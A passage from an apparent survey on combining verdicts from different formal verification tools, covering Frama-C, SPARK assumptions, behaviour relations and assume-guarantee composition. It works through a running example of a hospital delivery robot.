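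Neither Value nor Wp, two Frama-C analysers, can verify this program alone. Value estimates which values each variable can take. It can show that n is 55 and that the program stays inside the array, but it can't prove a statement about all n entries. Wp can prove that statement if it may assume that the loop counter always lies between 0 and n. Value can establish that this assumption holds at the start of the loop, which Wp can't do because it lacks the fact that n is at least 0. Together they verify everything except the outside function, which Frama-C marks as "admitted".

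Each entry in Frama-C's database records the analyser with its settings, the property, a local status (true, false or don't know), and the hypotheses the analyser relied on. An algorithm follows the hypotheses from entry to entry and computes an overall status for each property. If the entries amount to a proof and a refutation of the same property, the status is "inconsistent", which usually means one of the analysers is faulty.

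Hypotheses can form a circle, with A proved by assuming B and B by assuming A. This is normally a fallacy, but Correnson and Signoles avoid it by attaching every property to a program point and using a "blocking semantics", in which a run stops as soon as it violates any property. An analyser that reports "true" for A must have shown that A holds whenever a run reaches A's program point, provided the hypotheses held at every earlier point of that run.

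It follows that no run violates A. If a hypothesis fails, the run stops there and never reaches A. Any run that reaches A has therefore met all the hypotheses earlier, so A holds by the analyser's result. The circular reasoning is sound because each property relies only on what happened earlier in the run.

Real programs don't stop at a violated property, so a single "valid" in this sense shows only that A is not the first property to fail. If every property is valid, none can be the first to fail, so none ever fails, and the result applies to the real program too. An engineer therefore can't rely on one "valid" entry in the database without checking the others.

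Correnson and Signoles report a successful use on 50,000 lines of code representative of safety software in nuclear power plants. The argument covers only part of the hospital's problem because it applies only to requirements that fail at a definite moment. The safety engineer's requirement fails when someone comes within half a metre of the robot, but GF charged and the insurer's bound on probability have no such moment of failure.

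### Explicit assumptions in SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada for safety-critical software. Its tools prove that each part of a program meets its contract, assuming the parts it calls meet theirs. *Explicit Assumptions* (Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes a large system, which it calls Project X, that was only partly written in SPARK. One of the system's programs had 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C, which the SPARK tools can't analyse.

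The project kept a list of everything the SPARK proofs assumed about the C code and how its engineers checked each assumption. For example, they used an automatic rule checker to show that the C code had no hidden side effects, tests to look for run-time errors, and manual review to rule out interference between tasks. A generator produced matching data types for both languages from a single description. The approach proved reliable, but keeping the argument up to date took a lot of time, money and paperwork. Experts also had to write the list, because the tools didn't report their assumptions.

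Kanig and colleagues propose that every verification activity, formal or not, should output its results as rules of this form, known as Horn clauses:

> A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C

C is the claim and the As are its assumptions. Suppose a SPARK procedure P calls a procedure R. A successful proof yields, in slightly simplified form:

> Effects(R) ∧ Contract(R) ∧ Init(P) ∧ Nonaliasing(P) → Contract(P)

In words, P meets its contract if R changes only the data it declares and meets its own contract, and if every caller gives P initialised inputs that don't overlap in memory. If R is in SPARK, another proof can supply Contract(R). If R is in C, a test can supply it, though with less certainty. Once the rules are collected, a program can answer questions such as which unverified assumptions a claim depends on, or which claims lose their support if an assumption is false.

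Names like Contract(R) are tags with a fixed definition. Frama-C instead records hypotheses as formulas at points in the program. Formulas are more precise, but interpreting them requires a common account of how the program runs and uses memory. Tags need no such account, so they can connect tools with nothing in common, like the hospital's. But a tag is only as clear as its definition, and Kanig and colleagues warn that a claim such as "module M is correct" is far too vague to be useful.

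Some assumptions have little to do with software. In one example, a counter would overflow if the program ran for long enough, so the programmer records an assumption that it never overflows and gives the reason "system is rebooted every day". The proof is then sound only as long as someone keeps restarting the machine. No verifier can check that, but a reviewer who sees the assumption in the list can ask who is responsible for the restarts. The framework does not cover the correctness of the tools, the compiler or the hardware.

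### The Evidential Tool Bus

Kanig and colleagues planned to manage such rules with the Evidential Tool Bus. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (Beyer and Wehrheim, 2020) describes it as a framework for building assurance claims from different tools' evidence. It uses a variant of Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules from which a program can derive every consequence.

For the delivery robot, a fact might be that PRISM returned "yes" for a particular model file and formula. A rule might derive the insurer's claim from this fact and a signed review of the model. Someone who queries the claim can trace it through the rules to the evidence. The bus stores the models and programs along with the evidence, so an auditor can look up which version of the robot's model PRISM checked. Scripts can run the tools, and the language can describe entire verification workflows.

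The bus suits the hospital because it is meant for systems in general as well as software, and because it handles all claims the same way, whether they are about a probability or a distance. For the same reason, it can't check whether a rule is true. If someone writes a rule whose conclusion is too strong, the bus will apply it correctly and derive a false claim.

### Cooperative verification

In the systems above, tools mostly exchange finished results. Cooperative verifiers also exchange information that helps another tool. Beyer and Wehrheim distinguish this cooperation from a portfolio, where several tools try the same problem independently, and from algorithm selection, where a program predicts which tool will do best.

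The tools can exchange witnesses. If a verifier finds an error, it can output a violation witness, which describes a path to the error. Another tool can follow that path, or turn it into a test and run the program. If the verifier finds no error, it can output a correctness witness containing facts that help to rebuild the proof. Beyer and Wehrheim give the example of a loop that adds 1 to both a and b, which start at 0. The requirement is that a = b when the loop ends, and the witness states that a = b at the start of every round. A second verifier only has to confirm that a = b before the first round and that each round preserves this equality, which is much easier than discovering the equality itself.

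Tools can also divide the work. A verifier that runs out of time can output a condition, a description of the behaviour it has already covered. Few verifiers can read conditions, so a separate program called a reducer removes the covered behaviour to produce a smaller program, which any ordinary verifier can then verify. This is sound only if both tools interpret the condition in the same way. Otherwise the combined result can be "true" even though there is a part of the program that neither tool has examined. Beyer and Wehrheim therefore define witnesses, conditions and test cases as automata with an exact meaning.

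Getting tool developers to cooperate has been difficult too. Beyer and Wehrheim recall the Electronic Tools Integration platform, which let people combine verification tools over the web. It closed because integrating each tool took so much manual work and because developers hesitated to provide their tools.

Witnesses are now widely accepted, and a second version of their format fixes several known problems, according to *Information Exchange in Software Verification* (Beyer, Huisman and colleagues, 2025), the report on an April 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. But at the time of the seminar there was still no widely adopted format for exchanging partial results between automatic verifiers and deductive ones, which rely on users' annotations. Heizmann explained that the facts in automatic verifiers' witnesses are often not enough for a deductive verifier to complete a proof.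 One working group discussed how to split a verification task among several tools but ran out of time to discuss how to merge the results.

Monahan's talk at the seminar came closest to the hospital's problem. Monahan and colleagues had written requirements in structured English for an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a system that grasps spent rocket stages. They verified them with a mix of model checking, theorem proving and run-time monitoring. A tool did one of the translations from the structured English, and the researchers did the others by hand. Monahan hoped for a more systematic approach and suggested that institutions or Unifying Theories of Programming might help. So even researchers who use separate tools would like some of the guarantees that translations and shared foundations provide.

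### Questions that span several models

A record of assumptions can mention that two models must agree on something, but it can't check that they do. The Integration Property Language, which Ruchkin and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets an engineer write a formula about several models at once. The hospital might want to check this:

> For every route r on the ward staff's floor plan, if r is longer than 200 metres, the operator's MDP gives at most a 1% probability of running out of battery on r.

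The formula has a static part, about the routes and their lengths, and a behavioural part, about probabilities in an MDP. Each behavioural part stays in its own model's logic, such as LTL or PCTL. The method runs that model's usual verifier for each relevant route. An SMT solver then treats the verifier's answers as known values and decides whether the whole formula is true. Ruchkin and colleagues proved this procedure sound and tried it on a mobile robot, comparing a model of power use with a probabilistic planning model.

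The hospital could use the language to check some of its recorded assumptions, such as whether the insurer and the operator use the same blocking probability for each corridor. Someone would still have to match the corridors on the floor plan to states of the MDP, and a mistake there would make the answer meaningless.

### Vehicle and neural network policies

If the robot's policy is a neural network, proving facts about the network and proving facts about the robot's movements require different tools. Network verifiers can show that every input in some range leads to an output in some other range, but they can't easily reason about what happens over thousands of steps. Proof assistants can, but they don't handle the network's thousands of weights well. Vehicle, a tool by Daggitt and colleagues, compiles a single specification into both queries for the network verifier Marabou and definitions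 for the proof assistant Agda.

In their example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step it receives the car's current and previous distances from the centre line, x and y, and outputs c, a change in sideways speed. In the last step the car moved sideways by x − y. In the next step it moves by the same amount plus c plus any change in the wind, w, so its new position is:

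> 2x − y + c + w

Marabou verifies that 2x − y + c stays between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever x and y are within 3.25 metres of the centre. An Agda proof covers the rest, assuming that w is at most 1 and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The sensor's errors can shift 2x − y by at most 0.75, so the car is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The road's edge is 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

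Without a common specification, someone would have to write the property of the network twice, and the two versions might not match. Networks usually work with rescaled inputs, for instance, so "3.25 metres" might be 0.9 in the query to Marabou. Vehicle does this conversion automatically. Agda relies on Marabou's recorded answer without rechecking it, so the proof about the car is only as trustworthy as Marabou. The proof also assumes two things, one about the wind and one about the sensor, that need evidence from outside the proof.

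### A ledger for the delivery robot

The hospital could record its four results in the same way as Project X. The details here are invented.

| Claim | Tool and model | Assumptions | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docks: the robot docks after every alarm and never stops recharging | Spin, floor plan | blocked corridors always clear | porters' written duties |
| FewCollisions: at most a 0.001 chance of a collision in 1,000 steps | PRISM, Markov chain | a step lasts one second; about one sensor reading in a million is wrong | timing logs; manufacturer's tests |
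| KeepsDistance: at least half a metre from people for an hour | static verifier, equations of motion | nobody moves faster than 2 m/s; the sensor never fails | measured walking speeds; none |
| LowEnergy: at most 9.5 Wh per delivery on average | Storm, Markov chain | a trolley blocks one attempt in five | delivery logs |

All four claims also assume that the robot runs version 7 of the policy. Written as a Horn clause, the engineer's row is:

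> Version7 ∧ WalkingPace ∧ SensorNeverFails → KeepsDistance

A last clause combines the claims:

> Docks ∧ FewCollisions ∧ KeepsDistance ∧ LowEnergy → Approved

A simple program can now identify which claims a change affects. If the company updates the policy to version 8, all four claims lapse. If the hospital buys more trolleys, only LowEnergy needs rechecking. The program would also report that Approved still depends on the unsupported assumption that the sensor never fails. That assumption contradicts the insurer's, but the program won't detect the conflict unless someone adds a rule that the two can't both hold.

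People can find problems that no query would reveal. A nurse who reads the ledger might point out that staff run when an alarm sounds, much faster than 2 metres per second. The measured walking speeds are accurate but don't cover alarms, when the robot is most likely to be in the way. The engineer could repeat the verification with a higher speed, or the robot could stop moving during alarms. Stopping would break the ward staff's requirement that the robot return to its dock, so the engineer and the ward staff would have to talk.

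### The step outside the logic

The clause that leads to Approved is the weak point, because a person wrote it and no verifier has checked that the four claims together amount to what the hospital means by approval. Teuber and colleagues see the same weakness in contracts.

Cohen warns that a verification system can be unsound even if every component is correct, because its layers may use different assumptions or semantics. Armborst, Lathouwers and Huisman (2023), in *Joining Forces! Reusing Contracts for Deductive Verifiers through Automatic Translation*, found many such differences among three verifiers for Java, although their specification languages look alike. OpenJML assumes that a reference points to an object unless the user writes otherwise, and it checks for integer overflow. VerCors doesn't make that assumption about references, and it treats integers as unlimited. Armborst and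 colleagues' translator can reuse 81% of the annotations, but they don't guarantee that it preserves meaning. If tools for the same programming language differ this much, two parties in a hospital could easily mean different things by "collision".

One reply is that the combining step can sometimes be proved as well. Correnson and Signoles did so for Frama-C. *The Karlsruhe Java Verification Suite* (Klamroth, Lanzinger and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem for a simple programming language. It states that a program is correct if at least one sound tool verifies each assertion, even when every tool assumes the assertions it leaves to others. Again, this is because some assertion would have to fail first, and the tool responsible for it would have found the failure, since everything that tool had assumed up to that point was true.

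Klamroth and colleagues used this approach for a Java program that sorts an array. The sorting code swaps two numbers by operating on their binary digits, which the verifier KeY can't handle. JJBMC, which works with individual bits, verified the swap. KeY then assumed that the swap worked and proved that the sorting code only rearranges the array's contents, which JJBMC could not have done. Both tools read the same specification language, but JJBMC uses 32-bit integers, while the language uses unlimited ones by default. They checked by hand that this difference didn't affect their result.

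Both theorems require tools that analyse the same program under the same semantics, so neither applies to the hospital's four models. For those models, defenders of recorded assumptions can point out that every approach relies on assumptions that no proof can establish. A theorem in Lean about the robot also assumes that corridors clear and that the sensor is as good as its manufacturer claims. A ledger at least records such assumptions where porters, nurses and engineers can read them.

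This is a good defence of assumptions about the world, but a weaker one of assumptions about meaning, such as whether 1,000 steps of the insurer's model fall within the engineer's hour, because those could be proved and a ledger only lists them. Some of this checking can be automated without a full proof. KeY has a program that checks a collection of proofs for missing proofs, illegal circular dependencies and incompatible settings, including different treatments of integers. In 2022 it worked only for KeY's own proofs, and Klamroth and colleagues hoped to extend it to their other tools.

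## When separate results add up to one guarantee

No proof supports the clause in the hospital's ledger that turns four verified claims into an approval. *Heterogeneous Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Behavior Relations* (Rajhans and Krogh, 2012) gives conditions under which such a step can be proved, even when the models describe different kinds of behaviour. Its rule applies to any requirement that is true or false of a single behaviour, including the ward staff's and the safety engineer's. It does not apply to the insurer's or the operator's, because a single behaviour has neither a probability nor an average.

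### Behaviour relations and the conjunction rule

A behaviour can be a sequence of events, a curve over time or a mixture of the two. If two models produce the same type of behaviour, one can check whether the first model's behaviours include the second's. This check makes no sense for the ward staff's floor plan and the engineer's equations, because they have no behaviours in common.

Rajhans and Krogh therefore introduce behaviour relations. A behaviour relation is a set of pairs, each matching a behaviour of the whole system with a corresponding behaviour in one of the models. For the hospital, a system behaviour might record the positions of the robot and all the people, the battery level and the state of the alarm at every moment. The corresponding behaviour on the floor plan is the list of places the robot passes through, with the battery level in each. In the engineer's model, it is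 the robot's distance to the nearest person over time.

Let M₀ be a model of the whole system and S₀ the requirement it should meet. The parties have models M₁ to Mₙ, each with its own specification Sᵢ and its own behaviour relation Rᵢ to the system. The rule has three conditions:

- Abstraction: every behaviour of M₀ has at least one partner among the behaviours of each Mᵢ.
- Verification: every behaviour of each Mᵢ satisfies Sᵢ.
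- Joint implication: if a system behaviour has, for every i, a partner that satisfies Sᵢ, then it satisfies S₀.

If all three hold, every behaviour of M₀ satisfies S₀. To prove this, take any behaviour b of the system. By abstraction, b has a partner in each model. By verification, each of these partners satisfies its model's specification. By joint implication, b then satisfies S₀. In symbols, if Rᵢ⁻¹ of a set means all the system behaviours with a partner in that set, the proof is:

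> M₀ ⊆ ⋂ᵢ Rᵢ⁻¹(Mᵢ) ⊆ ⋂ᵢ Rᵢ⁻¹(Sᵢ) ⊆ S₀

Each ⊆ uses one of the conditions, in the order listed.

The parties' tools establish only verification. Somebody still has to establish abstraction and joint implication, and choosing a relation to make one easier can make the other fail. Abstraction is trivial if a relation pairs everything with everything, but then knowing that a behaviour has a partner that satisfies Sᵢ gives no information about the behaviour. A relation with very few pairs makes joint implication easier to prove, but abstraction fails because many system behaviours have no partner.

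The rule also explains the earlier conflict between the insurer's and the engineer's verdicts on collisions. The engineer's model has no behaviour that matches the system behaviour in which the sensor fails and the robot touches someone. The model is therefore not an abstraction of the system, so the rule doesn't extend the engineer's "yes" to the robot.

Checking abstraction rigorously requires M₀, which most projects don't have. Rajhans, Bhave and colleagues, who presented an earlier version of the rule in *Using Parameters in Architectural Views to Support Heterogeneous Design and Verification* (2011), acknowledge there that nobody writes M₀ down in practice. Abstraction then depends on engineers' judgement, though the rule at least specifies what they must judge, which is whether the robot can do anything that has no counterpart in the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical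 Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still lists combining different kinds of evidence as an open challenge.

Rajhans and Krogh give a companion rule for models that each cover only some of the system's behaviours, such as one model for day shifts and one for night shifts. Together the models must cover all the behaviours, and each model's specification must by itself imply S₀ for the behaviours that model covers. Engineers can nest the two rules freely.

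### A car at a stop sign

Rajhans and Krogh illustrate both rules with a car waiting at a stop sign to cross a major road, where another car is approaching at 20 to 30 metres per second. The waiting car may start only if the approaching car has not yet passed an imaginary marker 300 metres before the intersection. The requirement is that the approaching car never reaches the intersection while the waiting car is in its path.

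The waiting car can go straight or turn right, so they use the companion rule to split the problem into these two cases. For going straight, they use three models:

| Model | Contents | Specification | Why it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | position of the approaching car | it takes at least 9 s from the marker to the intersection | 300 m at 30 m/s takes 10 s |
| Crossing | motion of the waiting car once it starts | it clears the intersection within 8 s | 4.5 m from rest at 0.25 m/s² takes √(2 × 4.5 / 0.25) = 6 s |
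| Protocol | order of events, without times or distances | the waiting car never starts after the approaching car passes the marker | a model checker finds no exception |

Together, these specifications imply that the cars do not collide, although none of them refers to collisions. The argument has two cases. If the waiting car starts before the approaching car reaches the marker, it is clear within 8 seconds, while the approaching car still has to reach the marker and then needs at least 9 more seconds to arrive. If the approaching car passes the marker first, the waiting car never starts.

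*Supporting Heterogeneity in Cyber-Physical Systems Architectures*, by Rajhans, Bhave and colleagues, treats the same example at greater length and illustrates how abstraction can fail. The approaching car first appears between 400 and 420 metres from the intersection. In the protocol model, it always passes the marker and then enters the intersection. If someone moves the marker out to 410 metres, perhaps to add a safety margin, a car that first appears at 405 metres is already past the marker and never crosses it. The protocol model has no behaviour that corresponds to this car's. The model checker still returns "yes", but that result no longer covers this car.

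### A speed limit changed in one place

Models also share numbers, such as the top speed of the traffic, and these can become inconsistent when people edit the models separately. Rajhans and Krogh therefore list each model's parameters and write constraints that link them. They require every value the system allows to lie within the range for which the model was verified. In the example, the system allows speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and the traffic model was verified for 18 to 32 m/s, so the check passes. Another constraint requires the approaching car to take longer than the waiting car. They derive a maximum speed of 300 / 9 = 33.33 m/s from this constraint and the 9-second specification.

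Now suppose the authorities raise the speed limit, and someone updates the description of the system but not the traffic model. All three tools still answer "yes", because the models they checked are unchanged. What the constraints reveal depends on the new top speed:

| New top speed | Result of the check | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 m/s | within the traffic model's range | nothing |
| 33 m/s | outside that range, but below 33.33 m/s | verify the traffic model again with a wider range |
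| 35 m/s | above 33.33 m/s | change the design or the specification |

At 35 m/s, the approaching car covers the 300 metres in about 8.6 seconds, so the 9-second specification is false. The engineers could move the marker back to 315 metres, as long as the approaching car first appears beyond it. Or they could lower the specification to 8.5 seconds, which is still longer than the 8 seconds the waiting car may take.

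A program can carry out these checks because, as Rajhans and colleagues point out in the 2011 paper, the constraints are statements about real numbers in a logic that has a decision procedure. The researchers also require that the links between models do not restrict the system's original range. Otherwise, a badly written link could exclude the fastest cars, and the check would pass because it no longer covered them.

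Shared parameters can be related by an inequality instead of being equal. For example, a safety model may assume that messages take at most 0.5 seconds, while a network model calculates the actual maximum. The constraint is then that the calculated maximum does not exceed the assumed one. The method only handles numbers that stay fixed during a run, so it could not track how the robot's braking distance changes as a floor gets wet.

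### Two policies, each good for one thing

Separate searches can return different policies, as they did for the basement and the corridor. This can happen even when each requirement can be met with certainty. Suppose the robot carries a single dose of a drug that both Ward A and Ward B want. One tool reports that some policy delivers the dose to Ward A with probability 1, and another reports that some policy delivers it to Ward B with probability 1. Both reports are correct, but no policy can guarantee both deliveries, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1 under any policy.

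The difficulty is in the word "some". With π for a policy, the logic is:

> (for some π, φ) and (for some π, ψ) do not imply (for some π, both φ and ψ)
>
> (for all π, φ) and (for all π, ψ) do imply (for all π, both φ and ψ)

If the motor limits the robot's speed whatever the policy does, and no available action leads onto the stairs, then every policy keeps the robot slow and off the stairs. Requirements that each hold with probability 1 also hold together with probability 1, because each is violated with probability 0 and so the probability of violating at least one is also 0. A result about some policy can be combined with a result about all policies. If a search finds a policy that meets one requirement, and every policy meets the other, then the policy it found meets both.

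A hospital that has every tool verify its chosen policy should also compare the policy files, for example by their checksums, because two files with the same name may differ. It should also check that the results apply to the same hardware. Rajhans and colleagues compare each model's components and connections with a common description of the system, since otherwise the results "would technically apply to different systems".

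### Assumptions that no situation satisfies

A verdict usually has the form "if A, then G", where A is an assumption about the world and G is the guarantee. Two such verdicts combine into "if A₁ and A₂, then G₁ and G₂". This combination is always valid but can be useless.

Suppose the safety engineer had assumed that people walk at most 1.0 metre per second, so that the robot has time to stop. The ward staff assume that people walk at least 1.2 metres per second, so that they clear the corridor quickly enough. Each assumption is plausible, and each tool returns "yes". But no speed satisfies both assumptions, so the joint guarantee covers no situation in which anyone is walking.

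As with hypotheses in a host logic, the safeguard is to require that something satisfy all the assumptions at once. Zave and Jackson define consistency this way in *Conjunction as Composition*, for specifications written in different languages. The hospital can use a solver to look for one situation that satisfies every party's assumptions.

Passing this test is necessary but not enough. If the engineer raised the maximum to 1.2, the assumptions would be consistent, but only for people walking at exactly 1.2 metres per second. The stricter parameter check in Rajhans and Krogh's method requires both assumed ranges to include every walking speed that occurs in the hospital. If patients and staff walk at anything from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, the engineer has to assume a maximum of at least 2, and the ward staff a minimum of at most 0.5. Both parties then have to verify their requirements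 again.

Gibson (2026) shows in *Sheaves as a Means to Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* when it is enough to compare many parties' assumptions two at a time. In Gibson's example, electrical, thermal and mechanical engineers design one device. Each pair of teams shares an interface, and both teams must choose an option for it. If the two teams in each pair agree on their option, all the designs fit together into exactly one overall design. Gibson proved this in Lean.

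This works because each team commits to an exact value. Assumptions usually allow several values, and then checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose all visits take place in the same part of the day. The insurer assumes they are in the morning or the afternoon, the engineer assumes the afternoon or the evening, and the operator assumes the morning or the evening. Any two of these assumptions can hold together, but all three can't. Checking pairs is safe for ranges of a single number, such as walking speeds, because if every two ranges overlap, the highest minimum can't exceed the lowest maximum, so some value lies in all of them. In general, though, the parties should check all the assumptions at once.

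They can only do this if someone has written the assumptions down precisely. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers about systems in which software controls physical equipment, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often depended on where the system started, as it does for the car that first appears 400 to 420 metres away.

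### One word, two distances

Verdicts can also fit together on paper while using the same word for different things. Suppose the robot's software team proves that the robot brakes whenever a person is near. The safety engineer proves that if the robot brakes whenever a person is near, it always stays at least half a metre away. Together these seem to establish the engineer's requirement:

> G(near → brake)
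>
> G(near → brake) → G(d ≥ 0.5)

But the software team defines "near" as within 1 metre, and the engineer defines it as within 2 metres. At full speed, the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop. If it starts braking 2 metres from someone who is standing still, it stops 1.1 metres away. If it starts at 1 metre, it stops only 0.1 metres away, so the conclusion is false even though both proofs are correct.

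If the definitions were swapped, the argument would be valid. A robot that brakes whenever someone is within 2 metres also brakes whenever someone is within 1 metre, so the software team would have proved more than the engineer needed. Whether a mismatch is harmful therefore depends on where the word occurs in the formulas.

The remedy is a designation, an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the real world. This definition comes from the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which draws on a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson. For example, a designation could say that "near" means the closest point of a person's body is less than 2 metres from the robot's casing. No proof can show that a designation is right, but the parties can compare two designations in seconds. Behaviour relations expose the same mismatch more formally. One relation would set the label "near" at 1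 metre and the other at 2 metres, so the proof of joint implication would fail.

### What an over-approximation can show

The abstraction condition allows a model to have more behaviours than the real system. Results that would stay true whichever of the model's runs were deleted still hold for the real system. Other results may not, because the real robot may lack the runs they depend on.

"No run comes within half a metre of a person" and "every run recharges infinitely often" both pass this test, since deleting runs can't create a violation of either. The 2011 version of the rule covered only safety specifications, which rule out bad behaviour. The 2012 version covers any specification that amounts to a set of behaviours, including the recharging requirement (GF charged).

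The requirement "From every point, the robot can still get back to its dock" fails the test. Suppose the ward staff don't know whether a fire door will be open, so their floor plan allows both. In this model, the robot can always get back to its dock through that door. If the hospital keeps the door shut, the real robot can get stuck behind it. Including more behaviours in the model is cautious for "never" and "always" requirements, but it gives false assurance for "can still" requirements.

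| Result on the over-approximate model | Does it hold for the real robot? |
| --- | --- |
| No run comes within half a metre of a person | yes |
| Every run recharges infinitely often | yes |
| From every point, some run leads back to the dock | not necessarily |
| Some run comes within half a metre of a person | only if the real robot can produce such a run |

The last row concerns false alarms. In *PolyVer* (2025), when the model checker reports a violation, the tools for each programming language check whether the program's procedures can produce every step of it. If the process finishes, its answer is correct, provided the tools and translations are correct.

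In a search for a policy, adding options to the model can strengthen or weaken a guarantee, depending on who chooses among them. The guarantee is stronger when visitors have more options, because the policy must cope with all of them. But if the model gives the robot more options, the guarantee is weaker, because the search may find a policy that relies on something the real robot can't do, such as opening the fire door.

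Records of real trips are an under-approximation, since they contain only some of the robot's behaviours. One recorded trip through the fire door proves that such a trip is possible, which the floor plan can't do.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some assumptions are about other components rather than the outside world. Ideally those components have guarantees that support the assumptions, but often they don't. In interviews for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), 8 of 29 people said that connecting verified code to unverified components was a major challenge, because the unverified components may not satisfy the verified code's assumptions.

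Two components may each be verified under an assumption about the other. The parties would like to drop both assumptions and keep both guarantees. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show that this is sometimes valid and sometimes not. Two variables, c and d, both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d, so both variables stay at 0.

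Consider these two promises about the processes:

- c is always 0 if d is always 0.
- d is always 0 if c is always 0.

Both are true, and so is the conclusion that c and d are always 0. Now replace "always 0" with "eventually 1":

- c is eventually 1 if d is eventually 1.
- d is eventually 1 if c is eventually 1.

Each process keeps this promise too, because it would copy the 1 if the other variable ever became 1 and stayed there. But neither variable ever becomes 1, so the conclusion is false.

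The same thing could happen in a hospital corridor. The ward staff assume that a blocked corridor always clears eventually. Suppose a cleaning robot is blocking it, and the manufacturer has proved that the robot always moves on eventually if whatever is in its way does too. The delivery robot has the same guarantee. If the two meet head-on, they can stand there forever without violating either guarantee.

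Frama-C's argument about the first violation explains the difference. It works for "always 0", which can fail only at a definite moment, but not for "eventually 1". Researchers call properties like "always 0" safety properties.

To make the argument exact, Abadi and Lamport replace "M if E" with a stronger promise, in which the guarantee M lasts at least one step longer than the assumption E:

> For every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, then M holds for the first n + 1 states.

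The promise also includes the ordinary "if E, then M" for the whole run. A property counts as holding for the first n states if some run that starts with those states satisfies it.

With this definition, the case of "always 0" follows by induction. No states have occurred at n = 0, so both assumptions hold trivially, and both guarantees must hold for the first state. If both guarantees hold for the first n states, so do both assumptions, because each assumption is one of the guarantees. Both guarantees must therefore hold for the first n + 1 states. So c and d are 0 at every step. Ordinary implication would be too weak, because it allows both variables to become 1 at the same step. Both assumptions would then be false, so both implications would still be true.

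The induction also works for "eventually 1", but it doesn't prove that the infinite run satisfies the property. A 1 could still come after any number of zeros, so the property holds for the first n states for every n, even if the infinite run never contains a 1.

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem covers any number of components. Component i guarantees Mᵢ on the assumption Eᵢ, and the aim is to show that the whole system guarantees M on the assumption E. The theorem uses the safety part of each property, meaning the strongest safety property that follows from it. It requires that:

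1. The safety parts of E and of all the guarantees together imply each component's assumption Eᵢ.
2. The safety parts of the guarantees imply the safety part of M for as long as E holds and for one step after it fails.
3. E and all the guarantees in full imply M.

"Eventually 1" has only a trivial safety part, because any finite beginning is compatible with it. The safety part of the first process's guarantee therefore can't imply the second process's assumption that c is eventually 1, so the theorem correctly does not apply to these promises. "Always 0" is its own safety part, so it meets the requirement. In practice, the theorem works only if the components' assumptions about one another are safety properties.

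The usual way to satisfy this is to set a deadline. "The other robot moves within 30 seconds" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. Suppose each manufacturer must now prove that its robot's guarantee, with this deadline, lasts one step longer than the other's. The proof fails for a robot that just waits. If both robots wait, the assumption still holds at the last step before the deadline, but both miss the deadline at the next step. The manufacturer therefore discovers the problem before two robots get stuck in a corridor. A robot that backs away after 20 seconds, whatever the other one does, would pass.

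The parties can easily overlook a shared convention, as another of Abadi and Lamport's examples shows. Two queues in series, each with room for N items, should behave like one queue with room for 2N + 1, since the channel between them holds one more. In the most common way of writing such specifications, only one component acts at a time. The proof then needs an explicit assumption that two components never change their outputs at the same moment, because neither queue's specification rules this out.

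A requirement may still be true even if an attempt to prove it by combining circular promises fails. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several rules for combining such promises are sound but can't prove some true statements, mostly statements that something eventually happens. The parties may then need to analyse the components together in one model.

### Before conjoining verdicts

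The hospital could use the following checklist before it combines the verdicts. It applies to requirements on single behaviours.

| What must match | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Policy: all verdicts concern the installed policy, or all possible policies | compare checksums of the policy files |
| System: all models describe the same hardware, building and starting conditions | compare each model with one shared description |
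| Coverage: everything the real robot can do has a counterpart in every model | ask people who know the ward, and monitor the robot in use for behaviour that no model allows |
| Vocabulary: each shared word has one meaning, including units and the length of a step | write one designation per word and have every party sign it |
| Numbers: each model was verified for every value that can occur | run the parameter constraints after every change |
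| Assumptions: they can all hold together, and they do hold in every situation the hospital expects | give all of them to a solver at once, then compare the result with measurements |
| Type of claim: the result is about all runs, or the model has no extra runs | ask whether deleting runs could make the result false |
| Mutual promises: assumptions about other components can fail only at a definite moment | replace "eventually" with a deadline, and prove that each guarantee outlasts its assumption by a step |
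| Conclusion: the specifications together imply what the hospital wants | write out the argument and, if possible, have a proof assistant check it |

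## Finite runs, continuous time and branching futures

Even if the parties agree on every item in that checklist, they can still change a requirement by accident, because a formula's meaning depends on what it is evaluated on. An engineer can change that meaning without editing the formula, for example by evaluating an LTL formula on a finite log or an STL formula on a list of samples.

### When the run ends

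LTL describes infinite runs, but every test drive ends. LTLf, the variant for finite runs, uses the same operators. G p means that p holds at every step through the last, and F p means that p holds at one or more of those steps. The next operator, X p, has a strong and a weak version, as in LeanLTL. At the last step, strong next is always false and weak next is always true.

Suppose the robot must check its brakes directly after each delivery, so the requirement is G(delivery → X check). If the log ends with a delivery, strong next makes this a violation and weak next doesn't, and either choice is defensible. But if the requirement is that two deliveries never come in a row, G(delivery → X ¬delivery), strong next unreasonably forbids the robot from ending the day with a delivery.

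GF charged contains no "next", but its meaning changes more. G requires F charged to hold at every step, including the last. At the last step, no later steps remain, so F charged holds there only if the robot is charged at that moment. Conversely, if it is charged at the last step, then F charged holds at every earlier step too. So on a finite run:

> GF charged is true if and only if the robot is charged at the last step.

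On an infinite run, GF charged means that the robot is charged infinitely often, and FG charged means that from some point on it is always charged. On a finite run, both formulas mean only that the robot is charged at the last step. A robot that recharges forty times therefore fails if its battery is half empty when the log ends, while one that spends the whole day almost flat passes if it reaches full charge in the final second.

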